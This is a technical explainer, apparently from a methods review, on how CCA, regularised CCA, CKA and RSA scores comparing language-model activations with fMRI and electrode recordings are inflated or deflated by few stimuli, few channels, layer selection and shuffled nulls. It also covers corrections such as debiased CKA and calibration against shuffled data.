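The weights come from only one of the two matrices, so swapping model and brain changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that if we square both the correlations and the products hᵢ · xⱼ, the score equals the share of X's variance that an ordinary regression on Y explains. Projection-weighted CCA between a language model and a recording therefore resembles a regression that predicts the activations from the voxels and is scored on the same sentences used to fit it. So the weighting does not remove the inflation described in the previous section.

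### A penalty that turns one score into another

Regularised CCA uses all the components but limits the weights. Hrishikesh Vinod proposed the usual version, canonical ridge, in 1976. CCA maximises the correlation between Xw and Yv, where w and v are the two sets of weights. Canonical ridge instead maximises

(Xw)·(Yv) / ( √(‖Xw‖² + κ_X‖w‖²) · √(‖Yv‖² + κ_Y‖v‖²) )

where ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. Large weights increase the denominator, so a weighted sum that depends on tiny differences between near-identical voxels no longer pays off. The penalties κ_X and κ_Y set how strong this effect is.

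We can see what the penalty does by writing the score in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ be the i-th component of X, as a column of n numbers scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be its sum of squares before scaling, which is proportional to its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Without a penalty, the squared canonical correlations add up to

Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

because the uᵢ span X's subspace, the vⱼ span Y's, and this sum measures their overlap. The variances do not appear in it. Adding κ_X to the diagonal of XᵀX multiplies the contribution of each component by λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ_X), and the same happens for Y, so the sum becomes

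Σᵢ Σⱼ [λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ_X)] · [μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ_Y)] · (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

A component whose variance is ten times the regularisation penalty keeps 91% of its contribution, and one whose variance is a tenth of the penalty keeps 9%. SVCCA filters more abruptly, multiplying the components it keeps by 1 and the rest by 0.

As the penalties grow, the sum shrinks towards zero whatever the data, so Kornblith and colleagues divide it by an upper bound that shrinks with it. With both penalties at zero, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation. If κ_Y is zero and κ_X grows without limit, the factors for X become proportional to λᵢ, and the result is the share of X's variance explained by regression on Y. If both penalties grow without limit, it becomes

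Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

which is CKA in the form described earlier, known as linear CKA. The bound that leads exactly to CCA and regression differs from the one that leads to CKA, so no single formula passes through all three.

Suppose the model activations and the brain recordings each have two principal components, with variances of 9 and 1. In one case, the higher-variance components match perfectly and the lower-variance ones are unrelated. In the other, the reverse is true.

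| Score | Large components match | Small components match |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (no penalty) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 1 on both sides | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Penalty of 10 on both sides | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Linear CKA (unlimited penalty on both sides) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Regression of X on Y | 0.90 | 0.10 |

These differences arise because the penalty changes the definition of similarity. They are not due to overfitting, since the example has no noise. Analysts usually tune the penalty to improve prediction, and the best value depends on the noise in the recordings and the number of sentences. Two laboratories that tune their penalties separately may therefore report scores that measure somewhat different things. Kornblith and colleagues accept that a well-chosen penalty improves predictions on new data but argue that it makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

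*Multivariate patterns of brain functional connectome associated with COVID-19-related negative affect symptoms*, which relates brain connectivity to mood, describes a search over 20 penalty values between 0.01 and 0.99 for the highest first canonical correlation. Such a search guards against overfitting only if the analyst computes the correlation on data not used for fitting. On the fitting data, unpenalised CCA already finds the highest possible correlation, so the search tends to pick the weakest penalty available.

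### Recovering weak signals

With 50 dimensions on each side and 627 sentences, the detection threshold from the previous section is a true correlation of 0.29. In their review, Bykhovskaya and Gorin suggest that methods using only the canonical correlations probably cannot reliably detect signals below the threshold. They cite Johnstone and Onatski, who compared how probable a given set of canonical correlations is with and without a single weak signal. As the data grow, the ratio of the two probabilities approaches a random quantity rather than zero or infinity, so even the best test of this kind will sometimes be wrong.

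Regularisation can help if the analyst knows something about the signal in advance. Sparse CCA assumes that only a few columns matter, and smooth CCA assumes that neighbouring columns have similar weights. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that these assumptions can be hard to check in real data. Smoothness is plausible for voxels, since neighbours often respond alike, but it is meaningless for a language model's dimensions, which have no natural order. Ridge penalties and SVCCA favour signals in directions of high variance.

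Reducing the number of dimensions also lowers the detection threshold. With 20 dimensions a side instead of 50, an analyst could detect a true correlation of 0.18, provided the signal lies within those 20 dimensions.

### Where the brain-related signal lies

Principal components are computed from a model's activations alone, so they capture what varies most from word to word inside the model, which need not be what a brain recording tracks. Paris and Finn (2026) measured the size of this mismatch in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*.

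Paris and Finn used three datasets of people listening to speech: Zada and colleagues' podcast dataset, depth-electrode recordings from three patients watching the film *Cars 2* (about 8,000 words), and fMRI from eight people listening to stories. They took activations from five depths in each of six models: GPT-2, GPT2-xl, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B, RoBERTa Large and a GPT-2 with random weights.

They used reduced-rank regression. They first fitted a ridge encoding model, Ŷ = XW, where Ŷ holds the predicted brain responses and W the weights. They then found the k directions that account for the most variation in Ŷ and used W to find the corresponding k directions in the language model's activations. They projected the activations onto those directions, fitted a new ridge model with only k predictors, and scored it on held-out data. They did the same with the first k principal components and repeated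 both analyses for increasing k.

Each curve was summarised by the smallest k at which poorly, moderately and well-predicted electrodes or voxels all reached 99% of their best performance. Reduced-rank regression needed tens of dimensions, on average 20 in the podcast data, while principal components generally needed hundreds. Full performance required only 1–3% of the original dimensions, which for GPT2-xl would be 16 to 48 out of 1,600. The small reduced-rank models often did better than the full ridge model, which did not happen with principal components.

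An analyst who keeps 50 principal components before running CCA may thus discard much of what predicts the brain recordings, while one who keeps several hundred raises the chance level. Choosing directions by their fit to the recordings avoids both problems, provided the choice uses only the training data. If an analyst selects 20 directions using all the sentences and then runs CCA on the same sentences, the chance level is far above what the formula gives for 20 dimensions, because the directions were already chosen partly for their fit to noise.

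Paris and Finn also tested whether the directions generalise. They found the directions using data from all participants but one, then fitted a new encoding model to the remaining person's data using only those directions. Tens of dimensions were again enough. In the podcast and fMRI data, the borrowed directions needed about as few dimensions as directions chosen with that person's data included, and the gap was larger for *Cars 2*. Directions borrowed from a different dataset worked less well than a dataset's own, but better than borrowed principal components for every pair of datasets. Part of the loss probably comes from the change of text, since principal components also tended to transfer poorly between the pairs with the largest losses for reduced-rank regression (a correlation of 0.58).

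Paris and Finn note that the number of dimensions may be small because coarse recordings contain little signal, which a few dimensions can capture. They also suggest that the models may lack part of what the recordings contain. The small number therefore does not show that brain and model share only 20 features.

### Fitting on some sentences and testing on others

The most direct remedy for overfitting is to test the weights on new data. With CCA, an analyst fits everything on a training set, including the column averages, any principal components, the penalty and the two sets of canonical weights. The analyst then applies the same averages, components and weights to the held-out rows of X and Y and correlates the two resulting columns. If the matrices are unrelated, this correlation averages zero for any number of dimensions, and it can be negative.

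Most published examples come from studies that relate people's brain scans to their symptoms or behaviour, where each row is a person. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* notes that canonical correlations can be high and statistically significant but much lower in independent data. Its analysis splits participants into ten groups and selects features using only the nine training groups. *Improved Interpretability of Brain-Behavior CCA With Domain-Driven Dimension Reduction* fits its components on about 800 people and applies them to about 200 others, keeping family members on the same side of the split.

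Results can vary a lot between splits. *The functional overlap between respiration and global signal and its behavioral relevance* reports two analyses with ten folds each. The highest held-out correlations from a single fold were 0.42 and 0.47, but the averages across folds were 0.10 and 0.21. All four were statistically significant, but only the averages are fair estimates of the strength of the relationship.

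Errors in the estimated weights make held-out correlations too low and fitted ones too high. We can estimate both errors with Bykhovskaya and Gorin's formulas. Suppose an analyst fits 50 model dimensions and 50 brain dimensions on 502 independent sentences and tests on the other 125. The expected held-out correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the cosines of two angles, one for each side, between the estimated and true weighted sums.

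| True correlation | Largest correlation in the 502 training sentences | Held-out correlation, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The training correlations are almost the same for true correlations of 0 and 0.4, while the held-out correlations differ. But with 125 test sentences, the held-out correlation of unrelated data has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a single split would often fail to detect a true correlation of 0.4. A low held-out score can result from a weak relationship or too little training data.

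### What belongs inside the training set

Encoding models already use held-out data, but their scores can still be inflated if the test data influence any choice, including the penalty. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) describes nested cross-validation, which involved fitting each model on eight fMRI runs, choosing among 20 penalties by splitting those runs again, and testing on the ninth. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) reports fitting on nine stories, using only those nine to choose a penalty for each voxel, and testing on a tenth. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) instead describes a single penalty of 0.2, selected because it did best across the same kind of folds that produce the scores. One shared penalty leaves little room for overfitting, but the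 test data still influenced its selection.

Reporting only the best layer can inflate scores more. If GPT2-xl's 48 layers gave independent results and none had any relationship with the brain, the highest of the 48 held-out correlations would still average about 0.2, assuming each had a standard deviation of 0.09. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. An analyst can remove it by choosing the layer using only the training set, then scoring only that layer on the test set.

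The test rows also have to be independent of the training rows. As with encoding models, this means holding out whole passages, stories or runs rather than shuffled sentences, much as the studies of people kept families together. Even whole passages may not be enough in the larger reading experiment of Pereira and colleagues, because each topic has four passages. A model trained on the accordion passage has an advantage when tested on the clarinet passage from the same topic. Holding out whole topics is a stricter test of whether the match extends to new subject matter.

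Holding out a repetition of the same stimuli is a weaker test than holding out new stimuli. *Resolving the Connectome, Spectrally-Specific Functional Connectivity Networks* describes fitting CCA to each person's first two recording sessions and testing it on the last session. This shows whether the result holds up under new measurement noise in the same people. We would learn almost nothing about the model by applying this design to sentences. The model's activations for a repeated sentence are identical, so a matrix of random numbers with 1,600 columns could fit the brain responses to 627 sentences exactly and then predict the responses to a second reading as well as the responses to the first reading do.

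### Null comparisons that keep the time structure

A held-out correlation still needs a null baseline. In a permutation test, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the rows of Y so that they no longer match those of X, and reruns the whole analysis each time. The p-value is the proportion of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. *Lifespan Normative Models of White Matter Fractional Anisotropy* applies this test to held-out CCA, with 1,000 permutations, each averaged over ten random splits. The analyst has to repeat any search for a penalty or layer in each permutation, otherwise the real score benefits from a search that the shuffled scores did not have.

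A shuffling test is valid only if all orders of the rows are equally likely under the null hypothesis. This is not true of consecutive scans of a story, because neighbouring scans resemble each other. Suppose the prediction and the recording are unrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.8 between one scan and the next. Over 1,317 scans, the correlation between the prediction and the recording has a standard deviation of about 0.059. Shuffling removes the resemblance between neighbouring scans and gives a standard deviation of 0.028, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would find a significant relationship in about 22% of unrelated pairs.

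A circular shift avoids this by moving the whole recording forward by some number of scans and wrapping the end around to the beginning, so that scan 1 of the model is paired with, say, scan 60 of the brain. Both series keep their own time structure, except where the recording's end meets its beginning, but they no longer match. Paris and Finn used circular shifts to decide which electrodes and voxels to analyse, shifting responses within held-out folds for the electrode data and within each story for fMRI. They then corrected for the large number of tests.

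A story with 165 scans allows only 164 shifts, and shifts of a scan or two are almost the same as no shift. The smallest possible p-value from such a story is about 0.006, which is too large when a study tests thousands of voxels. Shifting several stories by different amounts gives many more combinations. For short passages, the analyst can instead shuffle whole passages and keep the sentence order within each one.

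### Confounds that survive held-out testing

Cross-validation and circular shifts guard against matches that arise by chance. They do not rule out matches that arise because model and brain are both related to some other property of the stimulus, since that relationship is present in both the training and the test data. Shifting the recording breaks its alignment with every property of the stimulus at once, so a score above this baseline could come from any of them.

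Paris and Finn could predict the loudness of each word more accurately from the directions in the models' activations that best predicted brain responses than from the same number of principal components. The models had received only a transcript, so their activations could not contain loudness. Paris and Finn think the activations contain linguistic features that vary with loudness, and that these help to predict responses to heard speech. This relationship would hold in new stories and for new listeners, who hear the same recording, so held-out testing would not remove it. To find out how much of a score it accounts for, an analyst has to measure loudness and include it as a competing predictor.

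## What does CKA measure, and how do few stimuli and few recorded channels distort it?

CCA and encoding models both fit weights, and most of the precautions in the previous section guard against fitting noise. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) fits no weights. Kornblith and colleagues recommended it for comparing neural networks partly because it can still distinguish matrices that have more columns than stimuli, where CCA always gives 1. But with few stimuli, CKA computed directly from the sample can be far above 0 even for unrelated data. Recording few channels can also push the score far below 1 for systems that match.

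### Two similarity tables

The analyst first centres the columns of X and Y, then builds the n × n table K = XXᵀ. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the model's activations for sentences i and j: multiply the two patterns dimension by dimension and add up the results. The entry is positive if both sentences push the activations away from their average in the same direction, and negative if they push in opposite directions. L = YYᵀ is the same table for the brain recordings. Linear CKA is

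CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

If we write each table out as one long list of n² numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The four-sentence example from the section on CCA gives these tables:

| Pair | Model (K) | Voxels (L) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with itself | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B with itself | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C with itself | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D with itself | 2 | 0 | 0 |
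| A and B, A and C | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A and D, B and C | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D, C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 8, all of which comes from sentences paired with themselves. The squares add up to 32 for the model and 10 for the voxels, counting each pair of different sentences twice because it appears twice in the table. CKA is therefore 8/√(32 × 10), or 0.45, while the mean squared canonical correlation was 0.67.

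Kornblith and colleagues point out that the sum in the numerator also equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. In the example, dimension 1 and voxel 1 have a dot product of 2, as do dimension 2 and voxel 2, and the other two pairs give 0, so the sum is again 4 + 4 = 8. CKA cannot be negative because this is a sum of squares. Using the columns also takes less computation when there are many stimuli. For the 30-minute story, K has 25 million entries, while the 1,600 dimensions of GPT2-xl and the 1,330 electrodes make about 2 million pairs of columns.

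CKA can also use a non-linear measure of similarity between sentences instead of the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and non-linear versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and brain studies almost always use the linear one.

### CCA weighted by variance

Linear CKA is the limit of CCA as its ridge penalty grows without bound, as shown in the previous section. CKA weights the overlap between two principal components by the product of their variances, while CCA ignores the variances.

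The earlier example becomes more extreme if each system's two features have variances of 100 and 1 instead of 9 and 1. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, if the systems share only the large feature, and 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, if they share only the small one. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5 in both cases. If the shared feature is large in the model and small in the brain, CKA is about 0.01.

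Paris and Finn's results suggest that the directions in a language model that best predict brain recordings need not have much variance. CKA gives low-variance directions little weight, so a model can have a high encoding score and a low CKA with the same recording.

A large irrelevant signal lowers CKA in the same way. Suppose a model has ten features of equal variance, and the recording contains an exact copy of all ten plus one unrelated signal, such as scanner drift, with nine times the variance of any one feature. CKA is 10/(√10 · √91), or 0.33. A regression from the recording to the model would still predict perfectly, and every canonical correlation would still be 1. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, faced this problem when training networks to solve a task differently from a reference network.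 If they had penalised CKA or RSA, a new network could have kept a copy of the reference solution in a few dimensions and filled the rest with irrelevant activity, bringing the score arbitrarily close to 0. They instead penalised how well the new network's activity linearly predicts the reference network's.

### When RSA and CKA are the same

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that RSA and CKA largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. The two came from different fields, and researchers often treat them as different methods.

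The squared distance between sentences i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Subtracting each row's and column's mean from the table of these distances and adding back the overall mean removes Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ and leaves −2Kᵢⱼ. The factor of −2 cancels when we take the cosine between two such tables, so linear CKA is exactly RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centred tables and cosine similarity.

Most RSA studies do not centre the rows and columns of their distance matrices, and this can change the result substantially. For example, suppose a one-dimensional model gives sentences A, B and C the values 1, −1 and 0, and a single voxel gives them 1, 1 and −2. The two columns are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 4, 1 and 1 in the model and 0, 9 and 9 in the voxel. Without centring, the cosine between these two lists is 1/3, and their Pearson correlation is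 −1. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, notes that no arrangement of three points in two dimensions can bring the uncentred cosine below 1/3.

Many RSA studies also define the distance between two patterns as one minus their correlation across channels. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that rotating the data changes this distance. The invariance to rotation described earlier therefore holds only for Euclidean distances.

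RSA and CKA scores can still agree fairly well in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people perceive scenes, compared RSA with a bias-corrected CKA across brain regions and found a correlation of 0.91. CKA gave higher scores than RSA in an object-responsive region on the side of the brain and lower scores in early visual areas. The proposed explanation is that CKA emphasizes a few dominant components.

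### Why unrelated data score above zero

In the four-sentence example, the whole score came from the diagonal of the two tables, where each sentence is paired with itself. A diagonal entry is the squared length of a pattern, so it is positive in both tables whether or not the model and the brain have anything in common.

We can calculate how much this adds for unrelated Gaussian data with independent rows. Let s_X be the sum of the variances of X's columns, and let d_X be its effective dimension. To get d_X, we add up the variances of X's principal components, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared variances. Ten components of equal variance have an effective dimension of 10, while the two features with standard deviations of 10 and 1 have an effective dimension of 1.02.

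- The n diagonal products KᵢᵢLᵢᵢ average s_X·s_Y each, and the other products average zero, so the top of the fraction is about n·s_X·s_Y.
- The n diagonal entries of K have squares of about s_X² each. The remaining entries, roughly n² of them, have squares that average s_X²/d_X. The squares in K therefore add up to about n·s_X²(1 + n/d_X), and those in L to about n·s_Y²(1 + n/d_Y).

Dividing gives

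CKA for unrelated data ≈ 1 / √( (1 + n/d_X)(1 + n/d_Y) )

This is the bias of plug-in CKA, the version computed directly from the sample. The table shows how large the bias is when both systems have the same effective dimension.

| Sentences | Effective dimension 10 | Effective dimension 50 | Effective dimension 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 627 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 384 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 243 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
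| 16 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The chance score for CCA depends on the number of dimensions, however small their variance. CKA's depends on the effective dimension, so adding many dimensions with negligible variance makes almost no difference. Noise raises the effective dimension by spreading variance over many directions, so a noisier recording can have a higher plug-in CKA with an unrelated model.

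The analyst has to estimate effective dimension from the same limited data. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the value computed from a sample, d̂, is too low, with roughly

1/d̂ ≈ 1/n + 1/q + 1/d

where d is the true value. If the true effective dimension is 100, then 416 words and 97 electrodes would give an estimate of about 44.

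For the chance level of plug-in CKA, though, the sample values are the ones needed. Shuffling the sentences of Y rearranges the entries of L but does not change their squares, so the bottom of the fraction stays fixed. The top, averaged over all possible shuffles, is the sum of K's diagonal times the sum of L's diagonal, divided by n − 1. The average score is then exactly

√( d̂_X · d̂_Y ) / (n − 1)

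An analyst can compute this in one line without shuffling. It agrees with the Gaussian formula, because d̂ for Gaussian data is about 1/(1/n + 1/d) when every channel is available.

It also covers whitened data, in which the analyst has reduced a matrix to k components and rescaled them to equal variance. The effective dimension of the sample is then exactly k, and the chance-level CKA between two unrelated whitened matrices is k/(n − 1), or about k/n. Whitening removes the differences in variance that CKA weights by, so CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation, which therefore has the same chance level.

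### Passages that stand apart

The tables contain products of whole patterns, so a few unusual stimuli can dominate them. Murphy and colleagues describe work by Davari and colleagues, who found that moving a subset of the data points changes CKA substantially. Davari and colleagues could also raise or lower the score at will without changing what the network does.

A few outlying sentences can sharply lower or raise CKA. For example, a model whose activations for 627 sentences have a sample effective dimension of 20 scores 1 against an exact copy of itself. If the four sentences of one passage in the copy all move in the same new direction, to about ten times the typical distance from the average, CKA drops to 0.34, although the other 623 sentences still match perfectly. Two unrelated systems with an effective dimension of 20 score about 0.03, but they score 0.89 if the same passage lies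 that far from the average in both. An abrupt head movement during one passage could cause such a shift in a recording, and unusual formatting in the text could cause one in a model. A shift this large is extreme, but recomputing CKA with each passage left out in turn would reveal smaller cases.

### Leaving out the diagonal

Since the bias comes from pairing each stimulus with itself, the obvious remedy is to leave those pairs out. Le Song and colleagues published an estimator that does this. It sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and replaces the sum of products with

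[ Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ − 2/(n − 2) · Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ + (Σᵢ aᵢ)(Σᵢ bᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the sums of row i in K̃ and L̃. The second and third terms centre the tables without using any stimulus twice. Debiased CKA uses this expression for the top of the fraction, and also for the two sums under the square root, with K̃ or L̃ paired with itself.

The numerator now averages exactly zero over all shuffles. Individual scores vary around zero, so debiased CKA can be negative. In the four-sentence example it is −1, compared with 0.45 for the plug-in version, but neither score is meaningful with so few stimuli. Debiasing hardly helps with the passage that stands apart, because its four sentences also have large products with one another. The two unrelated systems would still score about 0.86.

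Murphy and colleagues tested both versions of CKA on recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. They compared fMRI from three people for 720 images and MEG from three people for 1,854 images with two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For every comparison they computed CKA with the brain responses matched to the correct images, with the responses shuffled across images, and with random numbers in place of the brain data.

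Plug-in CKA was high even for random numbers. With real recordings, it rose from layer to layer in both networks, but it rose in the same way when the images were shuffled. The correct order scored slightly higher than the shuffled order for fMRI, but no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. With the images in the correct order, it was small but positive for fMRI and showed no alignment for MEG. Researchers who reported only plug-in CKA would have found a convincing trend across layers that did not depend on which image a person was looking at.

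Murphy and colleagues suggest that one part of plug-in CKA reflects the general structure of neural data and another reflects responses to particular stimuli. The shuffling formula supports this and identifies the first part, since the shuffled score depends only on the number of stimuli and the two effective dimensions. A trend in the shuffled score across layers therefore means that the layers' effective dimension changes.

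### Too few recorded channels

Murphy and colleagues also saw debiased CKA as a fix for the score's sensitivity to the number of channels. In one test, they compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Over this range, an approximation they quote gives plug-in scores from 0.07 to 0.71, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that this works only because the true CKA in the test is zero. If two systems are similar, debiased CKA still depends on how many channels the study recorded. An electrode array samples few of a region's neurons, and CKA computed from that sample differs from CKA for the whole population.

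The cause is again a quantity paired with itself, this time a neuron. To compute the bottom of the fraction, CKA compares each system with itself, so every neuron meets itself and adds a large positive term. On top of the fraction the neurons come from two different systems and no such pairs occur. The bottom is then too large and the score too small. When every neuron has the same variance, Chun and colleagues find approximately

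debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √( (1 + (d_X − 1)/q_X)(1 + (d_Y − 1)/q_Y) )

where q_X and q_Y are the numbers of recorded neurons. If two identical populations have an effective dimension of 300 and a study samples 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1. More stimuli do not help, because n does not appear in the formula.

The analyst has every unit of a language model's layer, so missing channels distort the score only on the brain side. If the brain activity has an effective dimension of 100, recording from 97 electrodes would give 0.70 times the true CKA, and 39 MEG sensors would give 0.53 times. One brain region could therefore score higher than another because it has more electrodes or a lower effective dimension. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, report that recording few neurons lowers both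 CKA and CCA scores. Using few stimuli can raise a raw score at the same time as recording few channels lowers it.

Chun and colleagues correct for this by also leaving out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. They tested the correction on electrode recordings from two monkeys that viewed about 20,000 photographs. The recordings came from the visual areas V1 (which responds to simple features such as edges), V4 (an intermediate area) and IT (which responds to objects). They first compared two separate sets of electrodes from the same area of the same monkey, where the true CKA is 1. Plug-in and debiased CKA were both much too low and varied with the number of electrodes. The corrected version was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

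They then compared the same area in the two monkeys and found a corrected CKA of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. Image-recognition networks also matched V1 better than IT, but they were about equally close to all three areas relative to the similarity between the monkeys. The higher V1 match alone therefore doesn't show that the networks model early vision better.

The correction assumes that the recorded channels are a random sample from a larger population, which ECoG electrodes are not. fMRI can record nearly every voxel in the language network, but each voxel averages over very many neurons, and correcting for the number of voxels cannot recover the differences between neurons within a voxel.

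### A distance without a ratio

Even with both corrections, CKA is still slightly biased, because the estimates in the fraction can each be right on average, but taking a square root and dividing introduces a new error. Chun and colleagues found this error to be small compared with the two that the corrections address. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that it cannot be removed entirely, because CKA has no unbiased estimator.

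They study a distance that avoids the ratio. Write ⟨K, L⟩ for the average product of corresponding entries in the two centred tables, in the limit of unlimited stimuli and neurons. The squared centered kernel distance is

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

This quantity is zero if the two systems arrange the stimuli identically and at the same scale. Each of its three terms has an unbiased estimator, which leaves out pairings of a stimulus or neuron with itself, so the sum of the three estimators is also unbiased.

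Xiong and colleagues also bound how much the estimate varies between samples. With M stimuli and N_X and N_Y neurons, the variance is at most a constant times (CKD²·ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. The bound does not depend on how complex the set of possible stimuli is, which is useful for language, where the variety of possible sentences is enormous. It also shrinks as the two systems become more alike.

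Stimuli and neurons contribute to ε as a sum, so the scarcer of the two limits the accuracy. The errors followed this pattern in trained image networks and in the monkey recordings that Chun and colleagues used. In the ECoG dataset with 416 words and 97 electrodes, ignoring the model's side, doubling the words lowers 1/M + 1/N by 9%, and doubling the electrodes lowers it by 41%. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of stimuli and neurons roughly equal if costs allow.

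They also work out how many times to present each stimulus. If the noise in different neurons is independent, one presentation is enough for an unbiased estimate. If the noise is correlated, as when a head movement affects many voxels at once, the estimate needs two presentations and must pair only responses from different presentations. Pereira and colleagues' data include three readings of each sentence, which would allow this as long as the analyst does not average them first.

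Without the ratio, the distance depends on scale, a limitation that Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious problem for comparisons with brains because GPT2-xl's activations and a voxel's response have unrelated units. Doubling every activation changes the distance without changing anything about the model that matters. Rescaling both systems to a common size first would bring back a ratio and its bias. The distance is better suited to comparing two recordings made with the same equipment.

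### Calibrating against shuffled data

Another way to deal with chance similarity is to measure it for each comparison and adjust the score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a procedure that works for any score with a known maximum. The analyst shuffles the rows of one matrix many times (200 in their simulations), computes the score each time, and finds the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

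(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

In their simulations with unrelated data, scores were inflated for two reasons. Wider networks scored higher because they had more dimensions relative to the number of samples. Deeper networks scored higher because reporting only the best layer inflates the score more when there are more layers to choose from. Calibrating each layer separately does not correct for choosing the best layer, so the analyst has to apply the same shuffle to all layers and calibrate the maximum.

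Gröger and colleagues then re-examined a well-known claim that language models and vision models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, linear CKA between the two models in a pair rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer increased systematically with model size.

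Mutual nearest neighbours, a different kind of score, finds the ten closest items to each item in each system and measures how far the two sets overlap. Its correlation with capability hardly changed, staying near 0.85. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, here about 0.01, and does not depend on the number of dimensions. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

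None of these models was compared with a brain, but language models also differ in width and depth, so a finding that larger models are more brain-like needs the same check. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration, like other shuffling tests, needs restricted shuffles when the data are grouped. It also corrects only for the score expected by chance. If recording from few electrodes lowers CKA to 0.7 times its true value, shuffling cannot detect the reduction.

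### Training a language model to match fMRI

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how large the chance component can be in a study of language. Rahbar fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open language models, on the 627 sentences from Pereira and colleagues. The training objective was both to predict the next word and to increase the plug-in CKA between the models' sixth layer and the fMRI responses. Rahbar reduced the fMRI responses to 128 principal components and trained the models on 16 sentences at a time.

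The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reached a CKA of 0.337 with the fMRI data, compared with 0.095 when it was trained without the CKA objective. The higher score is 62% of the noise ceiling, which Rahbar estimated at 0.54 by computing CKA between two halves of the participants. But models trained toward fMRI responses shuffled across sentences also reached 0.31, as did models trained toward random noise. Rahbar computed all these scores on the training sentences, so they do not measure how well the match extends to new text. The comparison between real, shuffled and random targets is still fair, because all were scored the same way.

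Rahbar also compared the targets with one another. The shuffled fMRI data scored 0.204 against the real data, and random noise scored 0.186. With 32, 64, 128 and 256 components, the shuffled data scored 0.051, 0.102, 0.204 and 0.409. Rahbar notes that these values match k/n to within 1% and presents this as a regularity observed in one dataset.

The formulas above give both numbers if the fMRI components were whitened. Two whitened matrices of rank 128 should score 128/626, or 0.204, and the formula also matches the scores at the other three ranks to three decimals. Gaussian noise with 128 columns is not exactly whitened in a finite sample, so its effective dimension over 627 sentences is about 106, which gives a score of √(128 × 106)/626, or 0.186. Without whitening, the first few components would have had much more variance than the rest, which would have lowered the shuffled score.

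The same formula may explain why training toward a meaningless target raised the score so much. For a model unrelated to a whitened target, CKA is about √(128·d̂)/626, where d̂ is the effective dimension of the model's activations. An effective dimension of 28 gives 0.095, the score of the model trained without the CKA objective, and one of about 294 gives 0.31. Training could therefore have produced most of the increase just by spreading the activations over more directions. The batches of 16 sentences encourage this because, with so few sentences, the diagonal dominates the target's similarity table. A model can then score well by making its 16 patterns equally unlike one another, whatever the target contains. Measuring the effective dimension before and after training would test this explanation, and training with debiased CKA would remove this incentive.

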